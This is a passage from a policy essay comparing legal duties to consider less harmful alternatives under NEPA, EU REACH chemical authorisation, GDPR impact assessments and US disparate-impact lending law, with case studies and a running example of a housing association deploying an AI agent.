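They may also miss some of the effect. The legal scholar Brad Karkkainen argues, according to Legal Planet, that agencies have a strong incentive to design projects so that they don't need a full impact statement, for example by adding measures to limit the harm. These improvements happen before there is a published proposal to compare with the final decision. But an agency can also avoid the work by dropping a project, even a useful one.

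### Long documents and delay

Critics of NEPA think it mainly produces paperwork and delay. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?*, a 2026 article in an American Bar Association magazine, cites studies that put the average time for an impact statement at around four years and the median at under three, so some very slow reviews evidently pull up the average. An article from the Environmental Law Institute cites a White House survey with an average of 4.5 years. The article argues that a shortage of agency staff and resources, not money, holds back large projects, and that reviews use up so much of both because of the risk of lawsuits.

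The documents can be very long. The Sandy Butte study had almost 150 pages of text, plus 12 appendices. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025) reports a statement of more than 3,600 pages for an 88-mile railway in Utah. In a passage quoted on the legal website Mondaq, the Supreme Court blamed intrusive judges for causing "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and write longer statements. This is plausible, because a court is more likely to fault an agency for leaving something out than for including too much.

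The *NEPA Effectiveness Study* by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, supports this view. It found that some agencies treated the statement as an end in itself instead of a way to make better decisions.

A review can delay a project by less time than the review itself takes, since developers also need money, designs and other permits. *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claims that federal reviews cause most delays and that opponents routinely use environmental lawsuits to obstruct new infrastructure.

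Fear of a lawsuit may lead an agency, in the same review, to take an alternative seriously and to add a thousand pages that nobody needs. But if most improvements come after the public reads the draft, very long documents hinder what seems to be the most useful part of the process. A housing association would need a much shorter and faster review. If its comparison took even a year, newer models would probably have replaced the ones it studied.

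### Weaker review since 2023

Congress and the courts have recently moved toward the critics' view. The American Prospect reports that Congress set time and page limits for impact statements in 2023, and in 2025 let applicants pay for faster reviews. Legal Planet's *Whither Permitting Reform for NEPA?* (2026) points out that page limits do not remove the risk of lawsuits, which is partly why the studies grew. A time limit may only produce a rushed study that loses in court.

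The central regulations have also been rescinded. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Council on Environmental Quality had no power to issue binding rules. President Trump ordered the Council to rescind its regulations in January 2025, and it did so the following month. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the rescission final in January 2026. Agencies now rely on their own procedures, which WilmerHale describes as generally less demanding. The old regulations had set out in detail the duty to invite and answer public comments. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NEPA Everyone Is Arguing About Doesn't Exist Anymore* raises the concern that agencies may keep consulting the public only while they face a real risk of losing in court.

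That risk has fallen since the Supreme Court decided the Utah railway case, known as Seven County, in May 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records an 8–0 ruling that judges must give agencies "substantial" deference in NEPA cases. The Court also held that the agency that approved the railway didn't have to study the effects of separate projects the line might encourage at either end.

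WilmerHale reviewed 44 later decisions that applied Seven County and found that agencies won more than 80% of them. When agencies lost, courts tended to leave the approval in place while the agency corrected its study. In one case, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. declared that "the era of searching NEPA review is over". Danko (2026), in *Recent U.S. Case Law*, reports that agencies won outright in all but one of the 13 appeals decided in 2025 after Seven County, and in every 2026 appeal decided by the time of that report. By subtraction, they won outright in only a little over half of the 2025 appeals decided before the ruling.

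The duty still has some force. Since Seven County, a court in Washington State has struck down a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on properly. But environmental groups told Inside EPA that they had become more cautious about suing (*Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses*, 2025). Farber's *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026) calls the Act "dramatically weakened".

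Congress may weaken it further. Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, describes a bipartisan bill that would shorten reviews and, critics say, narrow access to the courts. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* adds that more challenges would go straight to the appeals courts. The Senate passed the bill in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* (2026), but the House must still approve it.

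The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* discusses a different proposal, which would give agencies 180 days to correct faulty studies and let projects continue in the meantime. Critics object that courts could then no longer hold agencies to account, even in extreme cases.

Now that court review is weaker, researchers could test how much the threat of a lawsuit mattered by repeating Ruple and Capone's comparison for projects approved after Seven County. If agencies still reduce the harm between draft and final statements about as much as before, publication and comments probably caused most of the earlier reduction. If the reductions shrink, that would suggest that an analysis-only duty needs courts to enforce it, although the loss of the central regulations could have the same effect.

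## EU chemical authorisation: no permission if a suitable alternative exists

Under NEPA, a US agency can study a less harmful option and then reject it. The European Union is stricter about some of the most dangerous chemicals. A company that wants to keep using one often has to show that no safer alternative would work, and if it can't, the European Commission has to refuse permission. This procedure, called authorisation, is part of REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation.

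### From listing to review

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) quotes the main provisions. In outline, authorisation has six steps:

1. Listing: The EU identifies a chemical as a "substance of very high concern", for example because it causes cancer, harms reproduction, or persists in the environment and builds up in living things. The Commission can then add it to the authorisation list.
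2. Ban date: Each listed substance has a "sunset date", after which nobody may sell or use it without an authorisation or an exemption. A company that applies at least 18 months before that date can carry on until the Commission decides.
3. Application: The company describes each use and assesses the risks. It also submits an analysis of alternatives, covering their risks, their technical and economic feasibility, and any research it is doing on them. If a suitable alternative exists, the company must add a substitution plan with a timetable for switching.
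4. Expert opinions: The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) invites outsiders to send in information on alternatives. Its Committee for Risk Assessment and its Committee for Socio-economic Analysis then give opinions on each use.
5. Decision: The Commission drafts a decision and puts it to a vote of the member states.
6. Review: Every authorisation has a review period. A company that wants to continue beyond it must submit a report that looks at the alternatives again.

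The UK's Chemical Industries Association advises applicants in a guide to make their analysis robust and impartial, but the company writing the analysis wants permission. The consultation partly offsets this conflict of interest, because a firm that sells a safer pigment has good reason to contradict a rival's claim that no such pigment exists, and it may know the product better than any official. Such firms have no comparable role under the chemical-plant rules in New Jersey and California.

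### Two routes to permission

Some chemicals are harmless below a certain dose. If a company shows that it will control the risk by keeping exposure below that level, the Commission must grant the authorisation, even if a safer alternative exists.

Companies can't use this route for chemicals with no known safe dose, which include many that cause cancer, or for chemicals that persist and accumulate. For these, Article 60(4) lets the Commission grant an authorisation only if both of these conditions hold:

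- The social and economic benefits of the use outweigh the risk to health or the environment.
- There are no suitable alternative substances or technologies.

The condition about alternatives matters because a substance can easily pass a cost-benefit test even when society would do better to replace it. Suppose a pigment brings benefits worth €50 million and causes €5 million of harm, a net gain of €45 million over using nothing. A safer pigment is slightly duller and brings benefits worth €48 million, but causes only €1 million of harm, for a net gain of €47 million. Replacing the original pigment would leave society €2 million better off.

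ClientEarth's environmental lawyers argue in *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* that the focus on cost-benefit analysis favours continued use of a chemical over substitution. It will if officials compare using the chemical only with going without it, rather than with using an alternative.

The applicant has to show that no suitable alternative exists. A New Jersey plant, by contrast, can carry on even if officials reject its reasons.

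### Suitable for whom?

When the Commission decides whether an alternative is suitable, it must consider whether switching would reduce the overall risk, which guards against replacing one risk with another. It must also consider whether the alternative is technically and economically feasible "for the applicant".

Considering only the applicant's own position could reward companies for doing nothing. Suppose one firm that coats metal parts has spent five years developing a safer coating, while a competitor has done no research and would have to close for a year to switch. The competitor could get permission because it was unprepared, and could then undercut the first firm. The campaign group ChemSec says that authorising a chemical despite a suitable alternative "rewards the laggards and frustrates the frontrunners".

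Since a 2019 court ruling, the Commission has also had to consider whether a suitable alternative is available on the EU market in general, not just to the applicant. Under the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), an applicant that can't yet use a generally available safer alternative may still get permission, but it needs a substitution plan that credibly shows how it will switch. If the applicant could already use the alternative, the Commission should refuse.

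This seems a sensible compromise because it gives a firm with real difficulties time to change, without treating those difficulties as permanent. But it relies on someone checking that the firm keeps to its timetable.

### The lead chromate pigments

The 2019 ruling concerned two pigments, one yellow and one red, that contain lead and chromium. They give a bright, durable colour to bridges, cranes, warning signs and road markings. According to IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, lead can damage children's brain development, and the form of chromium in these pigments can cause lung tumours.

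In November 2013 the supplier DCC Maastricht applied to sell the pigments for six uses. During the discussions, two member states and Norway pointed out that nobody used them for yellow road markings in their countries. One of those member states had banned this use 20 years earlier. The Commission still granted the authorisation in September 2016, for up to 3,000 tonnes a year in total. Of the 28 member states, 23 had voted in favour and three against, and two had abstained.

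The Commission accepted that alternatives were on the market but considered them unsuitable because they didn't perform as well. It had decided that no loss of performance was acceptable, so even a paint that faded slightly sooner didn't count as a suitable alternative.

The authorisation also had the unusual condition that customers could use the pigments only where no other substance could technically achieve the performance they needed. They had to send ECHA detailed proof of this by the end of June 2017, more than nine months after the Commission granted permission.

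This condition largely repeated the legal test. The Commission would hardly have needed to add the condition if it had already established that no alternative existed for any of the six uses. In effect, the Commission left prospective buyers of the pigments to decide whether an alternative existed, and planned to collect the evidence later.

Sweden, which had voted against the authorisation, took the Commission to court. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had made a legal error in examining the alternatives. The Commission appealed. It agreed that the applicant had to prove there was no alternative, but argued that the General Court had demanded an impossible level of proof. It said any scientific assessment is somewhat uncertain because new information could overturn it.

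The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in February 2021, explaining that the General Court had not demanded absolute certainty. ClientEarth concludes that any "non-negligible" uncertainty about alternatives should lead to refusal. Applicants don't have to rule out every conceivable substitute, but the Commission can't grant permission while a serious doubt remains and rely on customers to resolve it.

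The Commission was right that performance matters, since a warning sign that fades could cause an accident. But allowing no loss of performance would protect almost any established product, because manufacturers have usually spent decades designing other things around it. It is more useful to ask how much performance each use needs. A crane may need to keep its colour for many years, while a plastic car boot cover, another of DCC's examples, probably doesn't.

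The case also took more than seven years from the application to the end of the appeal. The sunset date passed in May 2015, almost 16 months before the Commission decided, and DCC could keep selling the pigments in the meantime. For two of the six uses, including road markings, the review period was due to end in May 2019, about eleven weeks after the General Court's ruling.

### Chromium trioxide

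Factories use chromium trioxide to plate metal with chromium and protect it from corrosion. The chemical can cause cancer and genetic mutations. In 2020 the Commission authorised several uses after a company called Chemservice submitted an application that covered many other firms. The European Parliament challenged the decision, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of it.

MRF (2023), a Danish report on the case, explains that the Commission weighed the benefits against an inadequate risk assessment and relied on deficient information about alternatives.

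Part of the problem was how broadly the application described its uses. One use covered surface treatment in "various industry sectors", including architecture, cars and general engineering. An alternative coating that fails on an engine part may still work on a door handle. If both belong to the same use, evidence about the engine part can make it seem that the door handle has no alternative either. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025) concludes that applicants must describe a use precisely enough to make any uncertainty about alternatives negligible.

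The uncertainty about risk was similar. Measurements of workers' exposure at some factories are a poor guide to exposure at the others unless all of them use similar processes and protective measures. After the ruling, applicants must make clear that the factories do.

Under REACH, a company can hide alternatives by defining its use too broadly, whereas the risk under NEPA is that an agency excludes them by defining its purpose too narrowly. The housing association could define its use too broadly by asking for permission to use its agent for "tenant correspondence". It could cite a long, confusing complaint about damp to show that it needed a powerful model, then use the same model for messages as simple as "my tap drips".

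The Commission now expects applicants to divide their products into groups that need similar functions and levels of performance. Inspectors must be able to tell which group a product belongs to. Applicants must also justify why customers need that level of performance. If an applicant says customers won't accept less, it must show that it explained to them why the chemical needs replacing and tried to persuade them to accept lower performance.

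These demands affected other companies too. The Commission checked the pending applications and found 12 that didn't comply, mostly because the applicants hadn't properly justified the function or performance they needed.

Companies could still use chromium trioxide after the ruling. The Court kept the annulled authorisation in force until April 2024 to give the Commission time to replace it. The Commission missed that date, so the original application legally counted as still pending. The companies could therefore continue using the chemical, but the authorisation's conditions and monitoring requirements no longer applied. In May 2025, the Commission had still not made a new decision.

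The reversed burden of proof has a serious weakness. Doubt is supposed to count against the applicant, but it helps a company that can keep using the chemical while officials decide. Making every company stop while it waits would also be unfair, because a backlog could force factories to close. Letting companies continue under temporary conditions would make more sense.

### How much substitution followed

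Critics think the Commission has granted too many authorisations. According to ChemSec, attendees at a 2017 conference on the procedure heard that the Commission had granted them even where alternatives existed. In an open letter, *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, ClientEarth and ChemSec call the Commission's policy lenient "from the start" and say that errors like those in the chromium or lead rulings are not isolated.

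A low number of refusals would not by itself prove that the rule is ineffective. Companies with weak cases may never apply, because an application costs money and exposes their claims to rivals. The Chemical Industries Association advises firms to analyse the alternatives before they decide whether to apply. A firm that finds a good substitute at that stage can switch without applying, so some of the law's best results may not appear in the Commission's files.

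There are some signs of early substitution. The trade association Eurospace (2026) says that the space industry and others have already significantly reduced their use of chromium(VI), the hazardous form of chromium found in both the pigments and chromium trioxide. It gives no figure and has an interest in showing that industry is making progress without stricter limits. The number of applications suggests less progress. Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy, reports that the Commission received unexpectedly many applications for chromium(VI). Many firms evidently found that they had no good alternative, or that applying was cheaper than switching.

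An authorisation can also expire without ending the use. Chemservice's authorisation for treating tin-plated steel, which the Parliament had not challenged, ran out in September 2024. Nobody applied to renew it, but individual companies had already obtained their own authorisations for the same work. Moving from a shared authorisation to individual ones doesn't replace the chemical, but it may be an improvement, since officials can examine one company's process more closely than a whole industry's.

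Researchers could measure the law's effect by comparing sales of listed chemicals with sales of similar unlisted ones, before and after listing. But if companies replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, sales of the unlisted chemical will rise because of the law. The comparison would then exaggerate the benefit, especially if the replacement is just as dangerous.

### Regrettable substitution

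Regrettable substitution means replacing a hazardous chemical with another that turns out to be similarly harmful. Laws that list individual chemicals encourage it. REACH requires the Commission to compare overall risks when it considers an application, but a company that switches to an unlisted chemical before applying avoids that comparison.

To prevent this, ECHA has proposed chromium rules that also cover substances that could become regrettable substitutes, such as barium chromate, according to Freyr Solutions. Barium chromate also contains chromium(VI), so switching to it would not remove the main hazard. Covering a group of related chemicals closes this loophole, but it risks including some that are less dangerous or have no good replacement.

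### From permission to exposure limits

The chromium applications have overwhelmed ECHA's committees. CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 alone, the committees adopted five opinions on authorisation applications and agreed 11 draft opinions, with all 11 drafts concerning chromium(VI). The Commission has concluded that the delays undermine the protection of health and the environment.

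Joint applications would reduce the number of files, and the Commission still encourages them for companies with the same use and similar protective measures. But the Chemservice case shows that a joint application can be too broad to assess. When thousands of products depend on the same chemical, it is hard to keep applications both few and precise.

The Commission plans to take chromium(VI) substances off REACH's authorisation list and add them to its restriction list at the same time, according to the compliance firm EcoMundo in *European Commission Outlines Transition Towards Restriction of Chromium (VI) Substances under REACH*. A restriction sets common rules for everyone, so companies would no longer need individual permission. Authorities, rather than companies, have to make the case for a restriction.

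ECHA's 2025 proposal includes limit values for different types of use. ChemLinked reports that companies that don't yet meet the limits would have 18 months to improve their protective measures. A factory could install better ventilation and continue using chromium, even if a suitable alternative existed. Ventilation is an add-on safeguard, so the EU would partly give up its preference for removing the hazard.

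The Commission says substitution will remain central, and strict limits could encourage it by making chromium more expensive to use. The limits could also protect workers sooner than a permit system with a long backlog, particularly at factories no longer bound by the conditions of the annulled authorisation. Eurospace supports replacing authorisation with a more predictable system, but considers the strictest proposed limits disproportionate and warns that they could disrupt the supply of space components.

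The restriction is not yet law. The socio-economic committee's consultation ran until August 17, 2026, on a draft opinion covering 13 chromium compounds, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). Eurospace expected the final opinion in November. The Commission and member states must then agree on the restriction, and companies still need authorisation until it takes effect.

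A wider reform of authorisation looks unlikely for now. In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH, but its quality-control board rejected the proposal it prepared in 2025. On April 27, 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that there would be no proposal, because industry needed legal certainty. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that changes to the authorisation procedure appear to be no longer under consideration. The Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes, but *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) notes that it has not made clear which changes it will pursue.

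## Data-protection assessments: could a less intrusive method do the job?

In the EU, a company needs permission to keep using a chemical on the authorisation list. An organisation usually doesn't need permission to use people's personal data, but a regulator can order it to stop if it can't justify that use. Before it starts anything risky, the organisation must also assess in writing whether it needs to use the data in that way.

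This duty comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which for an AI system is usually the deployer. The organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its plans are likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, especially if they involve new technology. Three kinds of project always need one:

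- systematic and extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people
- large-scale use of criminal records or of sensitive data, such as health records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place

National regulators publish lists of other projects that need an assessment. Each assessment must contain at least four things:

1. a description of the planned use of the data and its purposes
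2. an assessment of whether that use is necessary and proportionate for those purposes
3. an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
4. the safeguards and other measures that will deal with those risks

The organisation must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and should ask the people affected for their views where appropriate. If the risk would still be high with the safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts.

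### The necessity test

An organisation can hardly show that a method is necessary without comparing it with others, although Article 35 doesn't mention alternatives. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, made this explicit in a standard form released for public consultation in March 2026. Under the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), an organisation should show that its method works and is the least intrusive. The evidence can include how well alternatives would achieve the purpose.

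Even if no less intrusive method would do the job, the chosen method must also be proportionate. A hidden camera might be the only reliable way to catch a thief in a changing room, but the intrusion would still be out of proportion to the theft.

The form is optional and doesn't change Article 35. It lists four possible decisions: abandon the project, consult the regulator, go ahead as planned, or go ahead with changes. Organisations don't have to explain which one they chose and why. A New Jersey chemical plant, by contrast, must at least justify calling an alternative infeasible.

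The GDPR also restricts the use of data itself, however good the assessment is. Article 5 limits organisations to the data they need for their purpose. Article 9 prohibits them from using biometric data, such as a scan of someone's face, to identify people unless an exception applies. An organisation can therefore break the law by writing a poor assessment or by using data unnecessarily.

### The school register in Sweden

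A secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tried using a camera to record which students were in class. The trial covered 22 students for three weeks, according to *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Registration took about ten minutes per class, and the school board claimed that automating it would save 17,280 hours a year. That would mean more than 100,000 registers a year, or nearly 600 on each of 180 school days, which seems a lot for one school.

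The board took some precautions. It stored the images on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cabinet, and it asked the students' guardians for consent. The Swedish regulator still found three sets of violations in August 2019:

- The school had intruded on students' privacy more than it needed to, because there were less intrusive ways to record attendance (Article 5).
- It had no valid exception for using biometric data. Consent didn't count, because students depend on their school and can't freely refuse (Article 9).
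- It had not done a proper impact assessment or consulted the regulator. The board had written a risk assessment, which concluded that there was no high risk, but it had not considered the risks to students' rights or whether the method was proportionate (Articles 35 and 36).

The regulator fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), according to IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019), and warned it against further use. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports that a court upheld the fine in 2021.

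The locked cabinet was an add-on safeguard. It made a leak less likely, but the regulator objected to collecting the images at all.

The alternatives had drawbacks too. Teachers could have kept taking the register themselves, but that was slow. Forrester's *A Lesson On Facial Recognition, Privacy, And GDPR From The Far North* describes a parallel trial of radio tags, which produced incomplete records because many students forgot to bring them. The regulator evidently didn't think an alternative had to work as well as the camera. That standard is much stricter than the one the European Commission applied to lead chromate pigments, where any loss of performance ruled out a substitute.

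### Serco's staff

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in the UK, used facial recognition to check when its staff arrived and left, and paid them accordingly. Two of the centres also scanned fingerprints. The scanning affected more than 2,000 employees at 38 centres. In February 2024 the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2024), ruled that it was unlawful under the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU.

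The ICO found that Serco had failed to show why the scans were necessary or proportionate when ID cards or fobs were available. Serco had also presented scanning as a requirement for getting paid and had not offered staff another way to clock in. The ICO issued nine enforcement notices, which gave Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven community trusts three months to stop scanning and destroy any biometric data that the law didn't require them to keep.

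Serco had to stop using biometric data even though it had written an impact assessment, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO’s Serco enforcement for biometric data use*. At the Richmond refinery, Chevron could avoid the duty to adopt a safer alternative by never writing one down. That wouldn't have helped Serco, because the ICO could name the alternative itself. A substantive rule like this removes much of the incentive to search carelessly, as long as the regulator knows what the alternatives are. That condition is easier to meet for ID cards, which most people understand, than for steels that resist sulphur corrosion.

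The regulator also has to find out about the problem. TLT's *Biometric data and the impact of the ICO's latest enforcement notice* reports that the ICO had received one complaint about the scanners, but it began investigating because one of its own employees noticed them at a leisure centre.

### A poor assessment of a proportionate use

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a police force's use of facial recognition at about 50 public events. The cameras scanned an estimated 500,000 faces and compared them with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, challenged their use.

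The court found the impact assessment deficient because the police had written it on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life. An organisation that assumes it is not intruding on anyone has little reason to look for a less intrusive method.

Even so, the court ruled that using the cameras was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. This comparison favours the police, since it weighs the benefits of the whole scheme against the harm to one passer-by.

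The police also lost because officers had too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, and because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased. The court issued a declaration to that effect. To use facial recognition lawfully, the force would need clearer rules and a better assessment, but it would not have to switch to another method.

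Sweden's regulator has allowed the police to use facial recognition to help identify suspects. It relied on their impact assessment but told them to set a time limit for storing the data, according to Digital Watch's *Swedish DPA allows the police to use facial recognition technology*. So a good assessment can be worth the effort for an organisation with a strong case.

### Shops looking for repeat offenders

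Australia and New Zealand have dealt with similar questions under their own privacy laws. Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, scanned customers' faces at more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021 to find people it had linked to earlier thefts or violence. The system deleted other customers' data within milliseconds. Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against Bunnings in 2024. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) describes the Commissioner's view that the company had chosen the most intrusive option.

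In February 2026 a tribunal overturned the main part of that ruling. According to the OAIC, the Commissioner's office, the tribunal used the same three factors as the Commissioner: whether the technology was suitable and effective, whether less intrusive alternatives were available, and whether the use was proportionate.

The Commissioner and the tribunal reached different conclusions partly because they defined the problem differently. The law firm KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* explains that the Commissioner wanted to consider all crime in the stores, including by first-time offenders. The tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower purpose of dealing with known repeat offenders. No other security measure could identify those offenders in the same way, so every alternative failed. Under NEPA, a narrowly defined purpose can also rule out alternatives.

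Bunnings had a reason to focus on repeat offenders. It estimated that the worst 10% of offenders were responsible for two-thirds of thefts, according to AAP's *Crime entitled Bunnings to snag shoppers' facial data*. But it presumably wanted to identify them to prevent crime, and guards or a better store layout might also have prevented some of it.

The tribunal also applied a fairly lenient standard. Bunnings only had to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe facial recognition was necessary, whereas Serco lost because it failed to show necessity itself. The cases also differ in that Bunnings faced violence as well as theft, in large stores that sell axes. But where the alternatives are debatable, the difference in the standard of proof could decide the outcome.

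Bunnings had still broken the law by not carrying out a formal, documented risk assessment and by not telling customers clearly enough about the scanning. The Commissioner did not appeal, but warned retailers not to treat the decision as permission to use facial recognition (OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*). In early 2027, the same tribunal is due to hear a case about Kmart's use of the technology, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

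The New Zealand supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island tried facial recognition at 25 stores for seven months in 2024, and the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, followed the trial. Its *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* records 225,972,004 scans, including repeat scans of the same people. They led to 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. That is one confirmed match for about every 187,000 scans, and nearly a third of the alerts were not confirmed.

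The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) found that the trial complied with the law. The regulator considered the intrusion high because the cameras scanned everyone who came in, but decided that the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. It also warned that the system might be biased, because it lacked training data for New Zealand's population, including Māori and Pacific people.

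Foodstuffs North Island published a new assessment, the *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report*, in 2026. Its stores had already tried extra security, staff training, better layouts and, in smaller shops, cannons that fill the room with fog. The company had also considered weapon detectors and cameras that flag suspicious behaviour. It rejected all of these as substitutes for facial recognition because none could identify previous offenders before they caused more trouble.

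Foodstuffs North Island reports an independent evaluator's estimate that facial recognition cut serious harm in the trial stores by 16%, but it gives no such estimate for any of the alternatives it rejected. Repeat offenders committed 58% of the recorded incidents, so a measure that deterred everyone could prevent more harm than one aimed only at repeat offenders. For a fairer comparison, the company could spend the same amount on facial recognition in some stores and extra guards in others, then count serious incidents at both.

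### What happens to ordinary assessments

These cases are a poor guide to ordinary assessments, because they reached a regulator or a court. Article 35 doesn't require organisations to publish their assessments, and they only have to send one to the regulator if they must consult the regulator or it asks for the assessment. So researchers have no complete public record for counting how often organisations discuss alternatives, change their plans or have their assessments checked. New Jersey's figures on chemical plants have flaws, but the state collected every plant's review and published a summary.

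A regulator could fill this gap by asking for a random sample of assessments. It could compare each first draft with what the organisation did, and check whether any changes came from considering alternatives. The EDPB form might help because it has space to log changes and to record whether each safeguard is planned, partly in place or working. The EDPB also calls publishing assessments good practice, except for sensitive details such as security arrangements.

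### How much of this carries over to AI

Many AI systems use personal data, so their deployers already have these duties. The housing association might well need an assessment for its repairs agent, because the technology is new and tenants' files may contain health information. To book a plumber, the agent needs an address, a phone number and a description of the fault, but not details of rent arrears or medical conditions. If the association gave it access to whole files, a regulator could object much as the ICO did to Serco's scanners.

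The association would also have to be careful about claiming benefits. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that a benefit that depends on an AI system's conclusions should count towards proportionality only as far as evidence supports those conclusions. If the association says that its agent will get urgent repairs done sooner, it should first show that the agent can tell which repairs are urgent. Mukundan and colleagues would also expect evidence for non-AI methods of judging people, such as job interviews. That seems fair, because an untested web form may be no better than an untested agent.

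However, a more capable system can be less intrusive than a narrow one. Facial recognition is narrow, yet the objection in all of these cases was to how much it intruded on people. For the housing association, a narrow program trained on past repair requests might use more personal data than a general-purpose model, because training it would require collecting thousands of tenants' old emails.

An AI system can also be dangerous without using personal data. Suppose the association lets an agent control the heating in its buildings, using only temperature readings from the communal boilers. The agent could leave hundreds of people without heat in January, but the GDPR wouldn't apply to it. The AI Act separately requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but only from some deployers.

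Where personal data is involved, the assessment does cover some of the hazard. The EDPB form has one part for harm that happens even when everything works as planned, and another for accidents, mistakes and attacks. An organisation must at least consider how someone could gain improper access to the data, alter it or make it disappear. The form also lets an organisation treat a risk as unacceptable because the harm would be extremely serious, however unlikely it is. On that basis, an association might decide not to let its agent delete tenants' records, even if the agent had never made a mistake in testing.

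## Lending models: the search for a less discriminatory alternative

A data-protection regulator can fault an organisation for ignoring a less intrusive method. US discrimination law applies a similar test to lenders, employers and landlords. A practice that puts a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, at a disadvantage can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court first recognised this principle, called disparate impact, in a 1971 employment case.

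Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe how a case works:

1. A rejected applicant shows that the lender's practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less harm to the group.

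A less discriminatory alternative is a practice the lender could use instead that would discriminate less. Under EU chemical authorisation, the company has to show that no suitable alternative exists, but in lending the loan applicant usually has to find one, without the lender's data. If the lender's practice is a statistical model, the alternative can be another model, and a computer can generate hundreds of them.

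### Why there are many near-equal models

Two credit models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. A lender can produce such models just by retraining from a different random starting point, according to Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The new model may be about as accurate as the old one but have a much smaller gap in approval rates between groups.

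How much room there is to find a less discriminatory model depends on the error rate. If two models disagree about whether someone will repay, one of them must be wrong. So two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants can disagree about at most 20% of them, and with error rates of 1% they can disagree about at most 2%. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, accept that an accurate model leaves little room for improvement, but say that models in areas such as lending often have high error rates.

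Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 500 from group B, and can choose between two models:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 600 (60%) | 570 (57%) |
| Group B approved | 240 (48%) | 270 (54%) |
| Group B's approval rate divided by group A's | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Total loans | 840 | 840 |
| Defaults | 42 (5.0%) | 43 (5.1%) |

Model Y nearly closes the gap but results in one more default. If the lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default, its profit falls 2.9%, from $189,000 to $183,500. One extra default in 840 loans could easily be bad luck, but if the difference persisted over a million loans, it would cost the lender about $6.5 million.

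### The Upstart monitoring

Upstart is a US company whose machine-learning model assesses and prices personal loans for banks and investors, using some unusual data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. The firm's last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), explains how the arrangement began and ended.

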